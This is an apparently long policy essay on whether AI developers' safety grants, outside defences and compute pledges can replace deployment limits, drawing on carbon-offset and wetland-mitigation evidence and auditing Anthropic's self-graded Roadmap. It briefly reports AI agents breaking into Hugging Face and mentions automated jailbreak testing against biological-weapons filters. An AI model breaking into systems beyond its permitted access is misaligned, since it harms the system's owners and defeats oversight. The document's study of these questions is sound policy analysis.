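Outside defences come closest to replacing a limit when they address the same threat, take effect before people can misuse the model, and produce a result that others can count. Suppose a developer blocks its model from attacking one browser. The browser's maker fixes all 300 flaws the model can find, and automatic updates reach nearly every user within four weeks. If outside testers then use the same model to search the repaired browser and find nothing serious, removing the block adds little danger.

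Even in this favourable case, the block can end because the danger has fallen, regardless of how much the developer spent. Anthropic's 2023 policy would similarly have let a model drop to a lower safety level if society's defences improved. The developer would also need to test the model again if a new technique made it better at finding flaws.

Most software is harder to update, and defenders with few resources may stay exposed long after others are safe. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to secure their systems. If 900 of 1,000 water utilities install a repair within a month and the other 100 can't, an attacker will look for the 100. A developer could truthfully report that 90 percent of utilities were protected, but the release would still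 endanger the towns served by the other 10 percent. On Barry and Cullity's account, protecting other towns does not make up for that danger.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) acknowledges that many of these defenders have small teams and ageing systems. A pilot gives an initial group of water systems and public bodies training and hands-on help as well as access to OpenAI's models. This support is more useful to a small utility than credits alone, because a utility with nobody to install fixes gains little from learning about more flaws.

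## Whether the benefit would have happened anyway

Suppose a developer pledges $100 million for outside safety research and pays in full. Without the pledge, the developer would have spent $60 million on the same work, and other funders would have contributed $10 million that they now spend elsewhere. The pledge therefore adds $30 million to funding for that work.

The $70 million is the baseline, or what would have happened without the compensating action. If every dollar does equal good, the pledge's additionality (*a* in the earlier comparison between research and delay) is 30 percent, because only $30 million of the $100 million is new. The true figure may be lower, because if funders choose the best projects first, the last $30 million goes to weaker ones.

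If a grant funds research that would otherwise have happened later, only part of the benefit is due to the grant. For example, if a grant produces a better filter in 2028 and developers would otherwise have had the same filter in 2029, the grant adds one year of protection, however long they use the filter.

### How a payment can fail to add anything

Some safety work makes a product easier to sell. A bank won't buy an AI agent that deletes its files, so developers will pay for research on preventing such accidents whether or not they have pledged to. The best evidence of whether a developer would have funded the work anyway is its own product plans and budgets from before the pledge. If three rivals that made no pledge spent about as much on the same problem, the pledge probably changed little.

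A developer can also relabel existing spending. The April company could move 40 of its filter engineers to a new nonprofit institute, pay their salaries through a grant, and announce $20 million for independent research. This would be visible in payroll records. If the institute gained 40 people while the company's own safety staff fell by 38, the grant added a net two people to safety work.

Other donors may leave a field when a rich company enters it. This is not always a loss, since a foundation that withdraws $10 million from filter research might spend it on DNA screening. To find out, an assessor would need the foundation's earlier grant plans and a record of where the money went. Rejected proposals are also useful evidence. The Alignment Project, for example, turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. If 30 of those found money elsewhere within a year, many of the funded projects probably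 would have too, since their proposals were stronger on average.

Even new money can fail to produce new work if there are too few qualified researchers. Suppose the extra $30 million employs 60 researchers for a year at $500,000 each, and 45 of them leave equally useful safety jobs that nobody else fills. The pledge has added 15 researcher-years of work, worth $7.5 million. An assessor could check where the researchers worked before and whether their former employers replaced them. The result may improve over several years, because higher pay attracts people from other fields.

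Finally, a law or an earlier promise may already require the work, as with Illinois's yearly audits or external evaluation under the European code. This is easy to check because statutes and published promises have dates. A company deserves no credit for obeying the law, even if it had been planning to ignore the audit requirement and paying the auditor does change what happens. Because a prediction of what the developer would have done misses this, Barry and Cullity use a moralized baseline, which includes whatever the developer already had to do.

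### When safer systems encourage more risk

If the research succeeds, the developer may use the extra safety to release something more dangerous, a possibility the arithmetic so far leaves out. Economists call this risk compensation. The standard example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *notes on risk compensation*, works out when this would happen with a single AI developer. In its model, an AI system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or is safe. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer sees the result and chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The chance of survival is

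*P* = *e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>

so it falls as *C* rises and improves as *S* rises. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. It chooses *C* to maximise its expected value,

*e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup> × (*C* + *k*)

One more unit of *C* makes survival more valuable but less likely. The gain and the loss balance when *C* + *k* = *S*, so the developer chooses *C* = *S* − *k*, and the chance of survival is *e*<sup>−(1 − *k*/*S*)</sup>. If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer chooses *C* = 0.

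If *k* is zero, this chance is about 37 percent regardless of safety work. If *k* is positive, which is the more typical case according to the post, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows the results for a *k* of 10.

| Safety work *S* | Developer's choice of *C* | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if *C* stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 78% |
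| 100 | 90 | 41% | 90% |

In this model, safety work leads the developer to choose more capability, because doubling *S* lets it have twice as much capability for the same risk. The post compares this to early aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The last column of the table matters most for substitutes. Doubling safety work from 20 to 40 raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent if a limit holds *C* at 10, but lowers it to 47 percent without the limit. A developer that offers research in exchange for dropping a deployment limit may therefore remove the condition that made the research protective.

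#### How far the argument holds

The result depends on the assumption that the developer can always gain by increasing *C*. If it instead gains nothing from raising *C* beyond 30, because it has run out of customers or computing power, it has no reason to raise *C* further once *S* passes 40. More safety work then makes everyone safer. The chance of survival is back to 61 percent when *S* reaches 60 and rises to 74 percent at 100. This seems to have happened in commercial aviation. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because passengers had little to gain from reckless flying.

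The post takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI, but notes that researchers who measure the effects of safety measures usually find some benefit. This is partly because users take time to adjust to a measure, and people are safer in the meantime.

One commenter replied that AI companies were not holding back much for the sake of safety, so they had little restraint to abandon. This objection was strong while it was true, but it was weaker by late 2026 because OpenAI had halted a rollout and Anthropic had delayed training. If better safeguards would end such delays, then funding them also helps bring about the releases that follow. The funding may still be worthwhile when the safeguards work, but the benefit is smaller than if the release schedule stayed fixed.

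The same commenter argued that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic company less likely to go ahead alone. Research that measures danger is therefore less open to the objection than research that makes a dangerous system easier to sell.

Overestimating how much safety work has been done can make survival less likely. If the developer always thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *S* at 20 and *k* at 10, *C* rises from 10 to 30 and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 22 percent. A company could make this error by believing its own publicity about a grant. Another commenter suggested that when people overestimate how much a project has reduced risk, it would help to publicise how little it has done so.

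The post recommends safety work that takes developers a long time to exploit, and work that protects people from systems already close to release without making much riskier systems attractive. A patch for the April filter is a better example of the second kind than a general technique that would also make the next two generations of models releasable. The post also suggests policies that both require more safety work and cap capabilities.

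### The argument from warning signs

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, companies had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, and politicians paid more attention. According to an argument made that year, if funded research had prevented the incident, it would also have prevented this response, so the total amount of safety effort might have ended up about the same over time.

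Suppose a $50 million grant prevents a minor accident that would have led developers to spend $200 million more on monitoring their AI agents. The grant prevents the damage from the accident, but total spending on safety is $150 million lower than it would have been without the grant.

Work that barely affects how often visible incidents occur is an exception to the argument. Examples are methods for verifying an international treaty and ambitious alignment research for much later systems. Companies have little commercial reason to do such work, so it is also less likely to replace their own spending. Political advocacy is also valuable under the argument, because someone has to turn an incident into a law. The argument stops applying once AI systems could take control from humans, since the next failure might then be the catastrophe itself.

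It also assumes that people respond to warnings sensibly and in time. The response to the summer's incidents was mixed. Some companies slowed down, but the White House accord has no legal penalties. For the April model, a visible warning might be a successful biological attack, and it would be hard to justify leaving a filter broken in the hope that the deaths would persuade legislators to act.

The argument doesn't clearly favour limiting deployment over funding research, because holding back a dangerous model also prevents incidents. But a company that publicly withholds a product gives people a reason to worry about it, while announcing a large grant may reassure them.

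### Research that the next model would make unnecessary

A grant can pay for new work and still add little if the next generation of models would have brought the same improvement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this might happen by checking whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks are just the more capable ones. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

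Ren and colleagues collected the scores of several dozen language models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and found the single combination of tests along which the models differed most, called the first principal component. For the chat models, this combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, so the researchers used each model's position on it as a capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are in reverse order.

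| Safety benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists tricks that get models to misbehave | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
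| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked general ability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely reflected capability. They blamed this partly on public relations and partly on researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to attract grants.

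A high correlation with capability suggests that more capable models will have a property anyway, so a developer shouldn't get much credit for funding work on it, though the property may still be important. Research on resisting jailbreaks looks much more likely than research on common misconceptions to produce benefits that wouldn't have happened anyway, because larger models were not becoming harder to jailbreak on their own.

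These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3. Later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency to behave unsafely with their user ratings and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and quality, where 1 is perfect. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09. On these measures, safety does not automatically improve with each new model, which leaves more room for funded research to make a difference.

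How closely a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how the test is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an AI agent's actions from unsafe ones. When they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71. When they counted only how often models recognised safe records, it was 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, so a small sample can mislead. R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models they scored.

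A developer that picks its metric after seeing the results could make almost any grant appear to have produced a benefit that would not have happened anyway. The developer should name the metric before the research begins and report how that metric changed in comparable models without the grant.

### What carbon offsets show

Carbon markets have dealt with the same problem for nearly three decades. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, which the Kyoto Protocol created in 1997, someone who built a wind farm in a developing country could earn credits for the emissions it avoided. Countries and companies bought the credits to help meet their own emissions targets. Each credit was supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that would have entered the atmosphere without the scheme.

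In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) analysed the scheme's rules and how projects had applied them. They judged how likely each type of project was to be additional and not to overstate its emission reductions. The likelihood was low for 85 percent of projects and for 73 percent of the credits that projects could supply between 2013 and 2020. It was high for only 2 percent of projects and 7 percent of credits.

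These figures are judgements about likelihood, not counts of projects that would have gone ahead anyway. INFRAS, a project partner, says in its summary, *Clean Development Mechanism*, that about eight in ten projects would most probably have happened without the scheme. That goes further than the study's headline figure, which also covers projects that needed the scheme to go ahead but whose benefits were exaggerated. Cames and colleagues thought, for instance, that cookstove projects often earned too little from credits to cover their costs, and that the emissions they avoided were considerably overestimated.

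Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. The studies measured the projects' effects through experiments or by comparing projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the scheme. Probst and colleagues divided the reductions these studies found by the reductions the credits claimed.

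| Project type | Share of credited reductions that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF<sub>6</sub>, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |
| All projects studied | Less than 16% |

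If 16 percent of credits represent real emissions reductions, a company would have to buy 625 credits to offset 100 tonnes. The projects studied cover a fifth of the market and may not be typical of the rest, but both reviews, which used different methods, found serious problems.

A wind farm sells electricity, so it may be profitable without credits. Destroying a waste gas such as HFC-23 usually earns nothing, so a factory has little reason to do it unless someone pays or a law requires it. Cames and colleagues therefore rated industrial gas projects as likely to be additional only where other policies did not already promote or require the work. In AI, a filter that business customers demand is like the wind farm, while research on verifying treaties is like destroying the waste gas.

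#### Why sellers and buyers both gain from an inflated baseline

Suppose a forest project prevents 1,000 tonnes of emissions. If the owner honestly estimates how much of the forest loggers would have cut down without the project, it yields 1,000 credits, which sell at $15 each for $15,000. If the owner exaggerates that estimate, the same project might yield 6,000 credits, which sell at $5 each for $30,000. The owner earns twice as much, and the buyer pays a third of the price for each tonne it claims to have offset. The extra 5,000 tonnes of emissions harm people who have no part in the sale.

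An outsider can't easily detect the exaggeration, because nobody can observe the baseline and the owner knows more about the forest than the regulator does. Probst and colleagues report that project developers could choose favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions. Low prices also attract the wrong projects. If credits sell for $5 a tonne and a genuine reduction costs $10, only someone whose project was going ahead anyway will want to sell.

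An AI developer that funded research instead of delaying a release would itself estimate how much of that research would have happened anyway, then use the resulting credit to release its own model. The researchers would have little reason to dispute the estimate, since an applicant who admits that the work would happen anyway may lose the grant.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

Carbon projects are numerous and similar enough to compare. For example, economists can measure tree loss inside and outside hundreds of protected areas. There are only a few frontier AI developers, each with different plans, and AI risk has no common unit like the tonne of carbon. So if AI safety grants were as likely as wind credits to fund work that would have happened anyway, it would take much longer to find out.

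Research also fails in a different way from forest protection. A grant may fund work that wouldn't have happened otherwise and still lead to no discoveries, or it may fund one discovery worth more than every other project in the programme. The 16 percent figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for AI safety grants.

In one respect, this should be easier to judge for AI. A carbon regulator deals with thousands of projects around the world, while an auditor could examine the safety budgets and payrolls of half a dozen AI companies in detail, if the companies agreed or a law required it.

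### Testing a claim of additionality

A developer that wants credit for safety spending could publish its planned spending, staff and projects in advance as a baseline, ideally before it has a model it wants to release. Once the model is finished, the developer has an obvious reason to claim that it had planned to spend very little.

An assessor could check that baseline against actual spending over several years. A developer that cut its safety budget by $30 million just before making a pledge would lower a one-year baseline by $30 million, but a three-year average by only $10 million.

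Suppose a developer spent $40 million, $60 million and $80 million on safety research in three successive years. In the fourth year it spends $160 million, including $10 million on audits that a new law requires.

| Step | Average as baseline | Trend as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending | $160 million | $160 million |
| After removing legally required work | $150 million | $150 million |
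| Baseline | $60 million | $100 million |
| Spending above the baseline | $90 million | $50 million |
| After a 50 percent discount for doubt | $45 million | $25 million |

The average gives the developer too much credit here, because spending had been rising by $20 million a year and would probably have reached $100 million without the pledge. For a fast-growing company, the assessor should use the average or the trend, whichever is higher. If the developer had already published a plan to spend more than either, the assessor should use that figure instead. However, because the baseline rises with past spending, a developer that expects to need credit later has a reason to keep its safety budget low now.

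Excluding legally required work also gives developers a reason to oppose new laws, because a company that gets credit for voluntary evaluation would lose it once evaluation became compulsory. An assessor could weaken this incentive by letting the credit continue briefly, but permanent credit would reward the company for doing what its rivals also had to do.

The discount covers what nobody can observe, such as whether other donors withdrew or researchers would have done similar work elsewhere. Fifty percent is an arbitrary starting point. The developer could get a smaller discount by providing evidence, such as what happened to rejected proposals and where the people it funded worked before. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the most information.

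A discount can't replace the other tests. Relabelling an existing budget costs almost nothing, so a developer that receives half credit can relabel twice as much, while one that pays for new research would have to spend twice as much. The assessor therefore needs to remove relabelled and legally required spending first, and apply the discount only to what remains.

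## What can be measured and checked

Even after working out how much of a developer's safety spending is new, an assessor has to trace the money through four levels to find out whether it made anyone safer. Inputs are the money, computing power and staff that go into the work. Outputs are what the work produces, such as papers, tests and tools. Adoption is the use of those results as working safeguards. Outcomes are the harm avoided.

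For the April company's grant, the input is $50 million. The outputs might be 30 papers and a prototype filter, and adoption might be four out of ten developers running the filter on their models. The outcome is the number of people who avoid injury because the filter stopped an attacker.

| Action | Easiest thing to count | Countable thing closest to harm avoided | Who could check it | How soon |
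|---|---|---|---|---|
| External research | Dollars granted | Developers using the new safeguard | An auditor with access to their systems | About two years |
| External evaluation | Tests run | Weaknesses the developer has fixed | The evaluator, by testing again | Weeks |
| Defences in society | Flaws found, doses in stock | Computers with the repair installed, DNA suppliers that refuse a dangerous test order | Software makers, or testers posing as customers | Weeks for software, months or years for biology |
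| Advocacy | Meetings held | Laws passed, though rarely who caused them | Anyone | Years |
| In-house goals | Staff assigned | Safeguards running on live models | The company, or outsiders it lets in | Months |

The counts closest to harm avoided are all measures of adoption. Nobody can directly count the attacks that would have happened.

### Why the easiest counts are furthest from risk

A developer controls its inputs, so it can count them on the day it spends the money. Later results depend on whether researchers find something, whether other developers install it, and whether attackers attempt an attack.

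Outcomes are also hard to measure because disasters are rare. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is 1 percent a year, and a new safeguard halves it. The chance of no attack in ten years would be 90 percent without the safeguard and 95 percent with it, so an assessor who saw no attack in that time would learn almost nothing about whether the safeguard worked.

When people are rewarded for something easy to count, the count becomes a worse measure, because they find ways to raise it without doing more of what it was supposed to measure. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. If a developer earned credit for each paper it funded, its grantees could split one study into three papers. If it earned credit for each outside test of its model, it could order 50 that it expected the model to pass.

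### Acres of wetland

American wetland policy has had this problem for decades. Under the Clean Water Act, a builder generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland. The builder must first avoid whatever damage it can and minimise the rest. The Corps can then require it to compensate for what remains, usually by restoring or creating wetland elsewhere. Since 1989 the federal goal has been "no net loss". Wetlands are valuable for what they do, for example by absorbing floods, cleaning water and sheltering wildlife, but the Corps mainly recorded their area.

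The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001), a US National Academy of Sciences review, drew on projects in Florida, Illinois and southern California, the scientific literature and government data. Between 1993 and 2000, the US Army Corps of Engineers allowed builders to fill about 24,000 acres of wetland a year and required them to provide 42,000 in return, which implied a net gain of 18,000 acres a year. But the council was not convinced that the programme was replacing the functions of the lost wetlands. It couldn't say how large the shortfall was, because the Corps had no record of which functions the filled wetlands had performed and too little data on the new ones.

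The National Research Council compared eight studies of whether builders had begun the projects their permits required. The share who had begun ranged from 28 percent in New Jersey to 100 percent in a small Ohio sample. The council cautioned that some of the studies were old or might cover state programmes. But it also found that Corps policy gave inspections a low priority, leaving them until staff had finished more urgent work such as deciding on permits.

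Other builders did what their permits required and still failed to produce a working wetland. Some worried that their sites would be too dry to count as wetlands, so they built permanently flooded ponds, even where seasonally flooded land would have been more useful. The Corps seldom required more than five years of monitoring, although some sites need up to 20 years to work properly.

Many wetland permits set targets for plants, which are easy to inspect. *Performance Criteria, Compliance Success, and Vegetation Development in Compensatory Mitigation Wetlands*, a study of 76 wetlands built between 1992 and 2002, found that sites often met targets for plant cover but often failed targets that required the dominant plants not to be weeds. The number of species planted, an input as research funding would be in an AI commitment, was apparently unrelated to the quality of the plant community.

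According to the National Wetlands Newsletter (2015), weak standards had led officials to judge poor sites successful, and in 2008 the government rewrote the rules to follow the council's recommendations. Oversight has since improved. *Clean Water Act* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 85 files from three Corps districts. Most of the files that should have contained monitoring reports did, and inspections were more common than in the districts GAO had studied in 2005. The three districts may not be typical of the other 35, and an inspection mostly shows whether a site complies with its permit.

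Measuring whether a substitute complies with the rules can lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring how well it works. *Compensatory Stream and Wetland Mitigation in North Carolina* (Hill, Kulz and colleagues, 2013) estimated from a random sample that 74 percent of the state's wetland projects met the regulations. If 74 percent of the 42,000 acres had complied, builders would have provided about 31,000 compliant acres, still more than the 24,000 they filled. But if each of those acres had worked only 70 percent as well as a natural one, together they would have been equivalent to fewer than 22,000 natural acres.

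Evidence from other countries is thin. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, 2019) screened 15,715 articles for observed results and found only 32 usable studies, from five countries. These covered 48 policies or individual offsets. Seventeen achieved no net loss, 15 did not, eight had mixed results depending on the measure, and eight couldn't be classified. None of the studies of forests showed success, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests.

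Seven of the 17 successes were whole programmes, and researchers had judged all seven by area. Individual restoration or creation projects did better when builders replaced more land than they damaged. Seven of the 11 projects that did so met every measure, compared with two of the 12 that replaced the same area or less. But zu Ermgassen and colleagues warn that many of the measures automatically rise with area, so a larger site could score well without being better habitat.

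A programme can also meet its own target while the total keeps falling. Between 2001 and 2011, Florida's scheme restored 58,575 hectares of wetland, but the state lost 5,600 hectares a year overall, possibly because the law did not cover many of the losses.

### Checking a pledge of money

An outsider can check a pledge only if its terms are specific. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that safety frameworks are too vague to verify. It cites UK government guidance that thresholds should be clear enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed them. A promise to "invest significantly", like the one in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, does not meet this standard, but it would if it specified, for example, paying $50 million in cash to independent researchers by 31 December.

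The company would first move the $50 million into an account that it could use only for the grants. Wetland schemes have a similar device called a financial assurance, money set aside in case the responsible party doesn't finish or repair a site. GAO found that nearly all the files it examined dealt with these assurances, but some didn't adequately explain how the assurances had been established. The auditor of a research pledge should therefore see the account's rules as well as its balance.

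Next, the auditor would match every withdrawal to a signed grant and a bank payment. The auditor would then write to each recipient, without going through the company, to ask how much money arrived, when, and on what conditions.

Suppose the company announces that it has granted the full $50 million. The auditor finds that $12 million is still in the account and that $8 million consists of credits for the company's own model. The other $30 million went to universities, but one of them tells the auditor that it returned $2 million because it couldn't hire anyone. So researchers have $28 million in cash, a little over half of what the company announced.

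These checks are cheap and could take a few weeks, but they only verify the input. Under some American wetland schemes, a builder could pay a fund instead of restoring land itself. The National Academy of Sciences' review explains that, before the rules changed in October 2000, the builder had met its obligation as soon as it paid, often before the fund had chosen a site. One recipient, the Nature Conservancy, expressly did not guarantee any results. An auditor could therefore have confirmed every payment to such a fund even if no land had been restored.

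### Checking a pledge of computing power

A pledge of a percentage of computing power has to specify the total that the percentage applies to. Suppose a company with a million chips promises 20 percent to safety research. If it uses 600,000 chips to serve customers and counts only the other 400,000, the pledge shrinks from 200,000 chips to 80,000.

The denominator should also reflect how fast the chips are. If the company gives its safety team 200,000 old chips that are each a quarter as fast as the other 800,000, the team has 20 percent of the chips but about 6 percent of the computing power.

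A pledge can promise a fixed amount of computing power or a fixed share of the company's total. As the total grows, a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of it. The table shows this for a company that pledges 20 units a year when it has 100, and whose total then grows fivefold every year.

| Years after the pledge | Company's total | Pledged amount | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
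| 1 | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 12,500 | 20 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 62,500 | 20 | 0.03% |

A weakness of OpenAI's 2023 pledge was that the safety team could run the same experiments in the fourth year as at the start, but the models it needed to study would probably be far larger by then.

Once the company has defined the terms, an auditor can check the usage logs. Large computing clusters run software that assigns jobs to chips, and it can record which team ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. The company could inflate the reported share by leaving chips out of the logged total, so the auditor should compare that total with purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills.

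The hardest step is deciding which jobs count as safety research. The company should write the rules, with examples of difficult cases, before it runs the jobs. The rules might count half of a job that makes a model both safer and more capable, or count it only if the company publishes the results, as in the AI Futures Project's scheme.

An auditor could check the labels in the logs by reviewing a random sample of jobs, since reading every job would be impossible. Suppose 20 percent of computing power is labelled as safety research. The auditor samples 400 of the jobs with that label, making each job's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used, and concludes that 80 were really ordinary product work. About a fifth of the labelled computing power was therefore mislabelled, and the true safety share is about 16 percent, with a sampling error of less than one percentage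 point either way. Disagreement about how to classify difficult cases could easily shift the estimate by more than that, so a second reviewer should classify some of the same jobs without seeing the first reviewer's answers.

### Work that nobody can measure

For some of the substitutes a developer might offer, only the inputs and outputs can be usefully counted. A company can list its meetings with senators, but not the votes it changed. Anthropic (2026) hopes that its Frontier Safety Roadmap will inspire other developers to publish their own. If one did, nobody could be sure that Anthropic's example was the reason. Basic research may have no practical use for ten years and then turn out to be essential.

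#### No credit

The simplest treatment is to give this work no credit, which also removes any reward for exaggeration. The wetland review supports this approach. The National Research Council found that nobody knew how to restore bogs and fens effectively, and strongly recommended that builders avoid damaging them. By the same reasoning, a developer that can't show that its compensation replaces a protection should keep that protection.

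The main objection to requiring measurable results is that developers would fund only work that produces them, which could leave the most valuable research unfunded. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on one of two projects. The first is a testing tool that will prevent $12 million of harm, which an auditor can confirm within a year. The second is a theoretical project with a 2 percent chance of preventing $2 billion of harm, for an expected benefit of $40 million, but nobody can confirm the result for a decade. A developer that wants credit will choose the tool, even though the theoretical project's expected benefit is more than three times as large.

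This is a serious problem if developers fund research mainly to earn credit. So far they haven't needed that incentive. OpenAI, for example, helped pay for the Alignment Project's theoretical work without asking for any relief from its other obligations. A rule that gives no credit for basic research still lets developers fund it in addition to meeting their other obligations.

#### Discounted credit

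An assessor could instead credit half of the estimated benefit. The theoretical project would then earn $20 million of credit and the tool $12 million, so the developer would choose the theoretical project. Partial credit makes sense because a benefit can be real even if nobody can measure it yet, but the uncertainty justifies crediting less than the full estimate.

The developer can inflate the estimate that the discount applies to. If it claims that the project has a 10 percent chance of success, the credit rises to $100 million. If the true chance is 0.2 percent, the project is worth $4 million. Experts could reasonably disagree over a range that wide, and halving the estimate does little to correct an error that large.

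Florida's wetland rules handle uncertainty better by releasing credit in stages. According to the National Academy of Sciences, a company that restored land to sell credits to builders could typically sell about 15 percent of them once it had protected the site and arranged the financing, and the rest only after officials had certified that the site met its standards. This works well when results arrive within a few years. But the theoretical project would earn only $6 million at first, 15 percent of its $40 million credit. That is half of what the tool would earn, so the developer would go back to funding the tool.

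#### Judging the process

The last option is to judge how the developer did the work. For basic research, an assessor could ask whether the developer held an open competition, let independent experts choose the projects and allowed researchers to publish. For advocacy, the assessor could ask whether the developer supported specific rules that would bind it as well as its rivals, and whether its trade associations lobbied against those rules.

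We judge doctors in much the same way, by the care they take, because a patient's outcome depends partly on luck. This approach rewards developers for difficult research that fails, and it is hard to see another fair way to assess a single long-term project.

But a good process can also become a routine that achieves nothing. Builders could plant the required species and still not create a working wetland, and a company could run an exemplary competition for research that no developer ever uses.

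The choice should depend on what the credit allows. If the credit would let the April company release its model with a leaky filter, the company should get none for work that can't be measured, because people would face the danger immediately, whatever the research later achieved. If the company has only promised to contribute to safety research in general, judging the process is reasonable, because one project's failure would leave nobody less protected than before.

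### A company that grades itself

Anthropic's Roadmap is the best current test of whether a company can usefully assess its own safety work in public. The company sets the goals, does the work and announces the results. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records each goal's original wording, target date and later changes, so readers can compare the results with the original promises.

| Goal | Target date | Result Anthropic reported by 19 October 2026 |
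|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April | Started two by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July | Complete as of 8 July |
| Explore a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September | "Broadly achieved", and in use |
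| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, its statement of principles for the model | 1 October | Partly done, then retired |

This record looks good, and Anthropic supports some of it with useful evidence. Anthropic compared its automated jailbreak finder with the best human entries in its bug-hunting programme, on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human programme ran for weeks or months.

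Most of the goals, though, were to start something, write something or build a prototype, which are inputs and outputs. The one goal that Anthropic retired, on the constitution, instead required continuing checks on the training of live models. One of those checks reviewed a sample of training material for serious conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company may be right that the check was redundant, but a check can also find nothing because it is not sensitive enough. Planting some known conflicts in the material would help to distinguish between these explanations.

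Anthropic admits that it also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It had expressed only moderate confidence in meeting the parts of this goal that depended on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and high confidence in meeting the rest. Interpretability became a regular part of its assessments, but the other testing fell short of the goal.

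Goals can also disappear after Anthropic has met them. The data retention report was supposed to lead to a new public goal or an announcement that there would be none. In May Anthropic announced that there would be no new goal, explaining that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true, but outsiders can no longer follow the work through the Roadmap. The May version of the Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) had a dated goal for alignment, but the October version has none.

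Some of the new goals are also easy to meet. One is that by 15 January 2027, Anthropic will either publish proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. It concluded that each lapse posed minimal risk. It also extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but a company that sets its own rules and judges its own compliance can loosen a deadline after missing it.

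GovAI, an AI governance research group, writes in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the Roadmap and Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make good arguments and then decides for itself what counts as a good argument. Anthropic's full-time staff can check some of its claims because they all see the Roadmap without the public version's redactions. METR's reviews of Anthropic have covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not the Roadmap.

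Outside grades can differ from a company's own account of its progress. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. The C+ was the highest overall grade among nine developers. The index grades a company's whole approach to safety, so a mediocre grade doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim to have met particular goals, since a company may meet all its goals and still have set them too low.

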